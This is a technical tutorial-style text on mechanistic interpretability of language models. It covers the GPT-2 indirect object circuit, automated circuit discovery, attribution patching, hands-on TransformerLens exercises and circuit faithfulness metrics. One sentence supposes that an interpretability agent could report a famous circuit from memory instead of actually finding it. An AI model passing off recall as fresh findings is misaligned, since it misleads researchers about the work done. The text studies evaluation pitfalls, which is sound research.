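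Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, affected the logits just as directly but in the wrong direction. They also attend to names, but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is mistaken.

They next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the same layers in which Nanda saw the information move to the last token. Corrupting these heads' effect on the queries shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

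These heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name.

| | Correct position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Wrong name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, while reversing the name signal only halved the logit difference in favor of the right name. Adding words at the start of a sentence had no effect, so the signal seems to encode relative position, such as the distance between the two mentions of "John".

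The duplicate-token and induction heads write the position signal at the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that patching these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching from sentences with a different subject in the same position had less than 8%. In repeated text, the induction heads would help predict "went" after the second "John", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John".

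Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, called backup heads, had started to contribute more, and one of the two negative heads had switched to helping the right answer. This is the OR pattern from the earlier example, in which ablating an important head can make it look almost irrelevant. The cause is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues suggest dropout during training, which would favour redundancy. Their choice of eight backup heads was partly arbitrary because it depended on a threshold for effect size.

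To test the whole account, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When "Mary had a good day" was added between the two clauses, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors.

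The circuit covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task, and their role remains unexplained. The task itself doesn't require the 26 heads that GPT-2 uses. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained small models on a symbolic version of the task, and one layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. GPT-2, by contrast, had to learn this behaviour along with everything else in its training text.

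### Automated search with ACDC

Finding the indirect object circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them, about 32,000 in the smallest GPT-2. It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it replaces what arrives along one incoming edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge for good if

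D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ.

D measures how much the remaining graph's predictions differ from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. The threshold τ sets how much change is acceptable, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect object task, it took 8 minutes and returned nine of the 26 heads. These nine can perform the task together.

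The heads are missing partly because of the method. Removing a negative name mover improves the logit difference, so a search for the graph with the best logit difference always discards it. Divergence counts a change in either direction, but ACDC still found the negative heads only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. ACDC also misses redundant components. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because removing that edge changes nothing, and keeps the other.

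Results also varied with the metric and the type of ablation. ACDC's AUROC for distinguishing the hand-found indirect object edges from the rest was 0.869 with divergence but 0.589 with the logit difference. Two other tests used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was certain. ACDC's AUROC on these tests was 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations, but 1.000 on both with zeros, which had worked poorly for Wang and colleagues. This may be because zero in a compiled model means that a signal is absent.

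For natural behaviours, a circuit found by hand is only an approximate standard for judging other methods, because the researchers who found it may have missed some edges and included others that don't matter. Famous circuits are an even worse test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent could report the circuit from memory instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the numbers of two induction heads.

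### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how quickly the metric M would change with a small change in each activation. If a is the activation in the corrupted run and a′ the one in the clean run, the estimated effect of the patch is

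(a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

This assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate from a to a′. According to Nanda, the estimate is decent for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, and poor for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real patches. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to edges and pruned those with the lowest scores. This did better than the automated methods of the time, including ACDC.

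The formula fails when the gradient at the starting point is far from the average gradient along the path. For example, M(a) = tanh(a) is steep around 0 and nearly flat beyond 2. Moving a from 3 to 0 changes M by −0.995, but the gradient at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimate is −3 × 0.0099, or −0.030, and the component seems irrelevant. Moving a from 0 to 3 starts at a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times the true change.

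Integrated gradients solve this problem by adding up the gradient along the whole path. The exact integral gives the exact change, and even a rough version comes close here. Dividing the path from 3 to 0 into three steps of length 1 and using the gradient in the middle of each gives

−(0.027 + 0.181 + 0.786) = −0.994.

The price is an additional backward pass for each step.

In a first screening, underestimating a component's importance is worse than overestimating it, because researchers will check the components that seem important but may never look at one that wrongly seems irrelevant. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two causes of underestimates. One is a flat region like the one in the example, which occurs when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. The other is cancellation, when positive and negative effects nearly balance and a small error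 in either hides the component. They proposed a fix for each and a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Calculating this term doesn't require the whole matrix, only its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches, they divide the path into several steps and apply the formula to each.

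In the tanh example, the correction changes the estimate from −0.030 to −0.118. This is still far from −0.995 because the curve is nearly flat at 3 and only becomes steep closer to 0. Taking three steps and applying the correction at each gives −0.898.

The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for real models. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

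| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

Five corrected steps took about as much compute as ten steps of integrated gradients and were about as accurate. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on the 8-billion-parameter model. For Pythia, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual questions, even the best method had an error of 32% to 64%, depending on the model, so these estimates cannot yet replace real patches.

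Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from curvature in how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature in the patched component. The two were almost uncorrelated, which explains why corrections based on the component alone had not worked well.

To find unreliable estimates, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the tanh example this ratio is about 3, far above their suggested warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half had a ratio above 0.3, but only 36% of the estimates above 0.3 were off by that much. Calculating the ratio already requires the second-order term, so the ratio is mainly useful for deciding where further steps or a real patch would be worthwhile.

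The correction can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the indirect object circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect in Zhang and Wang's ranking. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The corrected top 20 contained all 20 of the heads with the largest true effects, while attribution patching's top 20 contained 19 of them and missed head 4.11.

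### A search procedure learned from examples

ACDC and attribution patching search from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small network, called a policy, to do the search. At each step, the policy takes the remaining graph as input and either removes up to 30 edges, removes all the edges out of one component, or ends the search. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if the circuit's predictions differ too much from the full model's.

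Khadka trained one policy on twelve GPT-2 behaviours, which were variants of the indirect object task, the task with years, and the completion of Python documentation. The policy then found circuits for seven new behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she". For six of these, earlier work had identified the important components, and the policy recovered most or all of them. Briefly training the policy further on each new behaviour made the circuits smaller.

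The table compares the policy with ACDC. A pass is one run of GPT-2. The figures for the two new behaviours were measured after the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: passes | Policy: edges | Policy: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
| "He" or "she" (new) | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |

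ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of ten behaviours. For the tenth, naming a country's capital, no ACDC circuit came close enough to the full model. The policy's circuits matched the model somewhat better in three of the four cases shown, which may explain part of their larger size. The table also leaves out the about 600,000 passes used to train the policy and the about 40,000 used for extra training on each new behaviour. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can carry over from one behaviour to another, not that it reduces the total number of passes.

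The policy also depends on attribution patching, because 32,000 edges are too many for it to search. A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients first selects 3,000 edges, and the policy cannot restore any edge this selection misses. For nine of ten behaviours, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size made from the highest-scoring edges, so the policy improves on the scores it receives. But Khadka had to leave out induction, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 required a selection of about 16,000 edges.

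## What can a learner reproduce in a small exercise?

A beginner can repeat much of the basic work on probes and circuits with GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary laptop because its roughly 124 million weights take up only half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Three exercises cover the main methods: a probe for grammatical number, a search for induction heads, and patching between two prompts with different names. TransformerLens has published GPT-2 results for the second and third, but the closest published experiment to the first used BERT.

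### Software and hardware

The command `pip install transformer_lens` installs TransformerLens. Python 3.8 and 3.9 need version 2. Version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and changed how a program loads a model. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that earlier versions contained a rewritten copy of every model design, so support for new models lagged behind and the copies could differ from the originals. The new version wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models.

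```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The keys to the cabinet")
```

Most older tutorials load models with `HookedTransformer`. This still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

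The call to `enable_compatibility_mode` matters when comparing results with an older tutorial. The old loader simplified the weights by default, for instance by merging part of layer normalisation into the matrices that follow it. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader keeps the original weights unless the user requests this processing. The processing changes the model's activations but not its probabilities, so a direction fitted with one setting may not work with the other.

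None of the exercises needs a GPU. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* recommends one, but its published output comes from a run on a CPU. Memory is more likely to be a problem. GPT-2 returns 50,257 logits at every position, or about 0.2 megabytes, so 2,400 openings of six tokens each would produce 2.9 gigabytes. Running the openings in batches and saving only the logits of interest reduces memory use.

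### Exercise one: does GPT-2 use the number it encodes?

After "The keys to the cabinet", GPT-2 should give " are" a higher probability than " is". The hypothesis is that it does this with the help of a direction that separates plural from singular subjects.

A learner can choose 60 subject nouns and ten second nouns whose singular and plural forms are all single tokens. Combining every form of every subject with every form of every second noun gives 120 × 20 = 2,400 openings. The preposition "near" suits more pairs of nouns than "to". The learner can set aside 20 of the subjects, in both forms, for testing.

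Before fitting a probe, check that the model can do the task. A suitable measure is

G = mean of [logit(" are") − logit(" is")] over plural subjects − the same mean over singular subjects.

A general preference for " is" cancels out of G. If G is close to zero, the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of subject, so there is no behaviour to explain.

1. Record the residual stream at the subject noun and at the last word, before the first layer and after each of the twelve layers.
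2. At each of these 13 points and both positions, compute the difference of means on the training nouns and measure its accuracy on the test nouns.
3. Repeat step 2 with random labels.
4. Run the test openings again while removing the direction at one layer and position, and recompute G. Then do the same with random directions.
5. Repeat everything with a property that shouldn't affect the verb, such as whether the subject's first letter is in the first half of the alphabet.

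A learner can build a probe that classifies examples as singular or plural from a model's activations. For each layer and position, the learner computes the mean activation of the plural training examples, `m1`, and of the singular ones, `m0`. The midpoint between them is `mid = (m1 + m0) / 2`, and the unit vector pointing from the singular mean to the plural mean is `u = (m1 - m0) / length(m1 - m0)`. The probe labels a test example with activation `h` plural if `(h - mid)·u > 0` and singular otherwise. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

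    for each test opening:
        s = (h - mid)·u
        run the model with h replaced by h - s*u     # remove the direction
        run the model with h replaced by h - s*r     # r: random, length 1
    compute G for both edits
```

The code sets each activation's projection to the midpoint between the two class averages, rather than to zero. Suppose the average projection is 12 for plural subjects and 8 for singular ones, so the midpoint is 10. Setting every projection to 0 would also erase the difference, but it would push every opening far past the singular average, and the model might then answer " is" every time.

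The random edit is the same size as the real one. Projecting out one random direction would be too weak a control, because on average it removes only 1/768 of an activation's squared length.

A probe trained on random labels should have an accuracy of about 50% on new test nouns, and a much higher score suggests a leak. To measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang did, a learner can give each noun form one random label, then train and test on the same subjects with different second nouns. The 800 openings in the test set contain only 40 subject forms, so the accuracy from guessing once per form has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

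A learner can plot accuracy against layer, with one line for each position and each kind of label. A second graph can show G against layer without an edit, with the direction removed, and with the random edits.

The results at two points on these graphs are known in advance. Before the first layer, the activation at the last word depends only on that word and its position, so the singular and plural means are identical and there is no direction to find. If the probe works there, some of the nouns probably have more than one token. After the last layer, editing the activation at the subject noun cannot change G, because that activation does not affect any later position.

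### What Lasri and colleagues found in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on sentences from Wikipedia. They hid the verb and tested whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical number from one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the hidden verb. The table shows how many directions this removed and how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

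| Layer | Noun: directions | Noun: fall in accuracy | Hidden verb: directions | Hidden verb: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions cost at most 6 points at the embedding and at most 1 point anywhere else.

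A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, but erasing it in any layer from 9 on made no difference to the verb. The architecture guarantees this result in layer 12, as it does in GPT-2, but the results for layers 9 to 11 show that, for this task, BERT no longer needs the information still present there. At the hidden verb, number was almost fully decodable by the middle layers, yet erasing it from layer 8 had no effect, presumably because later layers could still collect it from other words.

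If GPT-2 works in a similar way, removing the direction should reduce G when it is removed at the subject noun in early layers or at the last word in late layers. The change from one position to the other may well happen at different layers than in BERT, because BERT reads the text on both sides of the verb and has a separate token in the verb's place, whereas GPT-2 has to predict the verb from the position of "cabinet", a noun with its own number.

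Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses different directions for grammatical number in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the verb, or the verb directions at the noun, had little effect. A probe trained on both kinds of word could read number perfectly from the masked verbs, but removing its directions there hardly affected BERT's predictions. A learner therefore needs to fit a separate direction at each position.

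The noun's grammatical number reached the verb mainly through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb from attending to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points, but when they stopped all words from attending to the noun, it fell by up to about 40. In "The keys to the cabinet", " to" and " the" are therefore worth probing as well.

### Reading the results of exercise one

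If removing the direction lowers G no more than random edits of the same size do, the hypothesis fails at that layer and position, however accurate the probe is. It may still hold at other layers or positions. A large fall in G doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the direction may overlap with another feature that the model uses.

The first-letter probe helps the learner interpret such a fall. If it beats its controls on new nouns and removing its direction leaves G unchanged, the learner has found information that is decodable but that the model doesn't need at that point to choose the verb. If the probe performs at chance, there is nothing to remove, and another property would be a better choice. If removing the first-letter direction reduces G as much as removing the number direction, the learner can check the angle between the two directions. Every subject appears in both forms, so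 number should largely average out of the first-letter direction.

It also helps to report results for singular and plural subjects separately, because a model may handle them differently. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied agreement in Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a short list of features. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject led the model to choose a singular verb, but the "singular" features had less influence. They suggest that the model marks plural nouns and treats unmarked nouns as singular, and they found similar results in two larger models. Some of the features that Pythia-70M put on plural nouns had no effect on the verb.

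Other common mistakes are choosing the layer using the test nouns, putting "key" in the training set and "keys" in the test set, and comparing "are" with "is" without the space before each word. The words without the space are different tokens from " are" and " is".

### Exercise two: find the induction heads

When a random sequence appears twice in a row, a model can predict the second copy only by using the first. The hypothesis is that GPT-2 does this with a few induction heads.

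TransformerLens uses ten sequences of 50 random tokens and repeats each sequence once. Its published plot of the loss at each position shows that the model predicts tokens very poorly in the first half and very well in the second.

```
x = T random token IDs
loss = loss at each position of the sequence x, x

for each head:
    score = mean attention from position i to position i - (T - 1),
            over all i in the second copy

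for group in [highest-scoring heads, random heads from the same layers]:
    replace the outputs of the group with their averages
    rise = new loss - old loss, separately for each copy
```

A natural baseline for the first-half loss is ln(50,257), or about 10.8, the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens. If the random tokens come from the whole vocabulary, no model can do better than this on average, and a model can easily do worse. For example, a model that gives half its probability to one plausible word and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of about 11.5 on almost every token. But the notebook draws only from tokens 1,000 to 9,999, which lowers the limit to ln(9,000), or about 9.1, so a first-half loss below 10.8 isn't necessarily a mistake.

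The first token of the second copy is as unpredictable as those before it, because nothing indicates that a repetition is about to start. The average for the second half should therefore exclude it.

The score uses T − 1 because that is how far back the token after the first occurrence lies. If T is 50 and the current token is at position 70, its first occurrence is at position 20, and the token that followed is at position 21, which is 49 positions back. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. In a heat map with layers as rows and heads as columns, head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 stands out with an extremely high score.

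A high score shows where a head attends on repeated text but not why. A head that always attended 49 positions back would get the same score. To check for this, a learner can repeat the measurement with another T, such as 30, and with two different random sequences in place of the copies. If the head still attends 49 positions back, it isn't matching tokens. Very short sequences are also misleading, because with T = 2 the target is one position back and every previous-token head looks like an induction head.

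The ablation tests whether the heads matter for the prediction. If they do, removing the top heads should raise the loss on the second copy far more than on the first, and far more than removing random heads does. If the loss rises equally on both copies, the damage is general. If removing one head does little, another may be doing the same job, so a learner can also remove the top two, four and eight together. The TransformerLens notebook doesn't include this test, but studies of other models found that removing induction heads greatly impairs a model's ability to continue repeated patterns.

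Random heads should come from the same layers as the top heads, because removing a head does more damage in some layers than in others. In another part of the notebook, setting one head in the first layer to zero raised the loss on an ordinary sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. It is also easy to pick the wrong head. In this example, the explanation refers to head 7, but the code removes head 8. Layers and heads are both numbered from 0.

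The published code for the score has a small flaw. It averages over 51 positions, the first of which is the last token of the first copy. If a head attends from that position to the first token of the sequence, as many heads tend to, its score rises by up to 0.02. This makes no difference to head 5.5 but could change the order of heads with low scores.

TransformerLens also includes tiny models that its creator, Neel Nanda, trained for this kind of study. The attention-only model with one layer is a good negative control, since a single ordinary layer can't form an induction head, and the two-layer version is a good positive control. Every training text for these models began with a start marker, and they will probably fail without it. Random tokens can also cause problems in larger models. According to a tutorial for Penzai, another library for examining neural networks, Google's Gemma tends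 to handle uniformly random token numbers poorly because it was trained on natural text.

### Exercise three: follow a name through the model

In the third exercise, the learner copies activations between prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same prompt with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The right answers are " Mary" and " John", respectively. The hypothesis is that the model first stores the decisive information at the repeated name and later moves it to the last token.

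TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses eight prompts, two versions each of four sentences. The table shows the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| First two names | Answer is the first name | Answer is the second name |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3.202 | 3.337 |
| Tom and James | 2.709 | 3.797 |
| Dan and Sid | 1.720 | 5.281 |
| Martin and Amy | 2.601 | 5.767 |

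The average difference is 3.552, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. In all four rows, the difference is larger when the answer is the second name. This could be a preference for certain names or an effect of their order. Separating the two would require also running each prompt with its names reversed, as in "When Mary and John …".

For each prompt, the corrupted version is its partner with the other name in the last clause.

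```
clean = average logit(answer) - logit(other name), on the original prompts
corrupt = the same quantity on the partner prompts, with the original answers

for layer in 0..11:
    for position in 0..14:
        run the partner prompts, but copy the residual stream at the start
        of this layer, at this position, from the original prompts
        recovery = (patched - corrupt) / (clean - corrupt)
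```

This takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs, each with eight short prompts. The learner can plot the recovery as a heat map with layers as rows and positions as columns, using a colour scale centred on zero so that negative values are visible.

A learner can catch errors by checking results against several values known in advance. Every prompt's partner is also in the set, so the corrupted average must be exactly the negative of the clean one, and the averages in the notebook are −3.55 and 3.55. Patching the repeated name before the first layer is the same as changing that word in the prompt, so the recovery must be 1. At all positions before that name, activations are identical in both runs in every layer, so the recovery must be 0.

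The published heat map shows information moving to the last token in layers 7 and 8, as Nanda found with a single pair of prompts. The patch replaces the residual stream at the start of each layer, so the change appears one row later, in rows 8 and 9, which makes it easy to name the wrong layers.

The notebook also applies the logit lens to the same prompts. Up to layer 7, the stream at the last token doesn't favour the right name. Attention in layer 9 contributes almost all of the logit difference, and the later layers reduce it. This fits the patching result, because the model has to move the information to the last token before heads there can use it to choose a name.

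High recovery at the words between the repeated name and the end, such as " gave" or " bag", would count against the hypothesis, because it would mean the information travels through those words. A pattern that disappears with new names or sentence structures would also count against it.

Tokenisation causes many of the errors in this exercise. Both names must be single tokens, and all prompts need the same number of tokens, or the code will compare different words. Another common problem is an edit that stays active after a run stops with an error, silently affecting every later result until the user calls `reset_hooks()`. In attention patterns, a head that attends to a word copies from that word's position, which in later layers may hold information that has little to do with the word.

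The same code can test number agreement. If the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet", the heat map shows where information about the subject's number moves through the model before it predicts the verb. A learner can compare this map with the layers where removing the probe's direction changed G in exercise one.

### Courses, viewers and puzzles

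ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, offers free tutorials with tests and solutions. TransformerLens recommends two of them, on induction heads and the indirect object circuit, which go further into the second and third exercises. In early 2026 ARENA added a set of exercises on linear probes, in which learners repeat Marks and Tegmark's work on truth and Apollo Research's work on deception. In another new set, learners build attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt, and then use an existing library for building them. Each set takes about one or two days. Some tasks deal with failures. In one, the learner has to explain why a steering experiment doesn't work.

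NNsight is an alternative to TransformerLens for reading and editing activations. It can also send experiments to the servers of NDIF, a US research project that hosts large open models, so users don't need their own powerful hardware.

Bau Lab's *Week 1*, the opening of a course by a research group at Northeastern University, uses an NDIF tool that applies the logit lens without programming. Students ask a model to translate from French to Chinese and look in the middle layers for the English words reported in an earlier study. They then design experiments to distinguish three explanations: the model works in English internally, the unembedding matrix favours English tokens, or the effect comes from how the text is split into tokens.

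On 9 June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, introduced HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads. It covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. After exercise two, a learner can use a viewer like this to see whether a head that continues random sequences behaves differently on ordinary text.

Learners who want to practice without a tutorial can use Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which provides small networks trained on simple tasks. The learner has to work out the algorithm each network uses. In one puzzle, the network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. In another, it finds the largest number in a list. That puzzle has a one-layer version for single digits and a two-layer version for two-digit numbers. Each puzzle includes trained weights and a notebook that runs in a browser. The lab publishes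 the puzzles monthly and planned to resume in September 2026 after a summer break.

Some exercises don't need a computer. In a collection from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, readers write down the weights of an attention head by hand so that it carries out a given algorithm. For an induction head, for example, they choose weights that make the last 7 in "7, 3, 9, 7" attend to the 3.

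## How far can a discovered circuit be trusted?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between "Mary" and "John" keeps 87% of GPT-2's logit difference when they ablate all the heads outside it. This score doesn't show that they found the whole mechanism, because a circuit that omits known parts of the mechanism does slightly better by the same measure. That smaller circuit has 13 of the 26 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit falls short by 0.46.

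### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues therefore judge a circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, F(C) is the same average for the circuit alone, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K such that removing v after K changes the circuit's logit difference substantially.

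Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only A is faithful but incomplete, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the model still produces the behaviour through B. A circuit containing both is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is removed, removing any part of A destroys the behaviour.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest test of completeness. Every head passed the test of minimality, but the test was lenient, since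 some heads changed the logit difference by little more than 1%. The 13-head circuit had passed the test of faithfulness, but it failed the test of completeness even on random sets and whole classes.

Definitions of a complete circuit vary. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) call a circuit complete if the model fails when they ablate it. They studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula. When they replaced all the activations under study with ones from altered formulas, the plus sign was still among the model's top three predictions in 99% of cases, so no circuit for addition could pass their test with this ablation.

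### What a score above 1 means

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a normalised score:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline).

Each score is a logit difference, and the baseline is the model's score when every component's activation is replaced with its activation from a contrasting prompt. Suppose the full model scores 3 and the baseline is −1. A circuit that scores 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. A circuit that scores 3.8 has a faithfulness of 1.2, and one that scores −1.8, which is below the baseline, has a faithfulness of −0.2.

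A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 is no better than one with 0.8, because both differ from the model by the same amount. A score above 1 can arise when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of boxes and their contents, followed by changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what a box contained. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, their circuit for objects from the initial list ranked the right object among the top answers more often than the full model did. They infer that some heads outside the circuit suppress these objects, much as the negative name movers suppress names.

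The faithfulness score is also unstable when the baseline's score is close to the full model's, because the denominator is then almost zero. For one set of prompts, Rai and colleagues found that just resampling the test prompts could change a circuit's faithfulness by about 1.22, so they excluded that comparison.

### Choices that change the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. They then re-tested the indirect object circuit, varying one methodological choice at a time.

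| Change in method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher |
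| Average the percentages for each prompt | Much higher |

The last change is only in how the results are combined across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%, the mean of 75% and 200%. Wang and colleagues used the first method.

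The indirect object circuit is specified as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions should be the fairest test, but this gave a median score well over 100%. The circuit also matches the model only on average, and not on many individual prompts. With the original type of ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

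Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In one of their examples, a tiny compiled transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which excludes the connection from the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, which makes the connection essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted it as part of the correct circuit, and their search with activations from other inputs had seemed to fail on this model. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

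For the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation is suited to explaining how GPT-2 predicts that a name should follow, while mean ablation is suited to explaining how it predicts which of the two names. A paper that reports a faithfulness score should therefore describe the ablation it used.

In a later study, van Breda and Acar used several methods to search for the circuit that produces the symbol "log" in a formula. Mean ablation yielded a circuit of 50 components that ranked "log" first in 66% of cases. Replacing activations with those from altered formulas yielded a circuit of 84 components that did so in 26%. The full model did so in 31%. They conclude that mean ablation isolates working circuits most reliably, but the circuit it found does not reproduce the model's behaviour, since it ranks "log" first about twice as often as the model does.

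### One circuit for two tasks

The prompts used in the search matter as much as the ablation. Rai and colleagues combined two tasks that GPT-2 can do, indirect object identification and sequence completion, in which the model has to continue a repeating list of names. After "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", the right answer is "Rachel". They used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find one circuit for each task and one for an equal mixture of both. Each circuit contained 5% of GPT-2's connections, or about 1,600.

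| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on indirect objects | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

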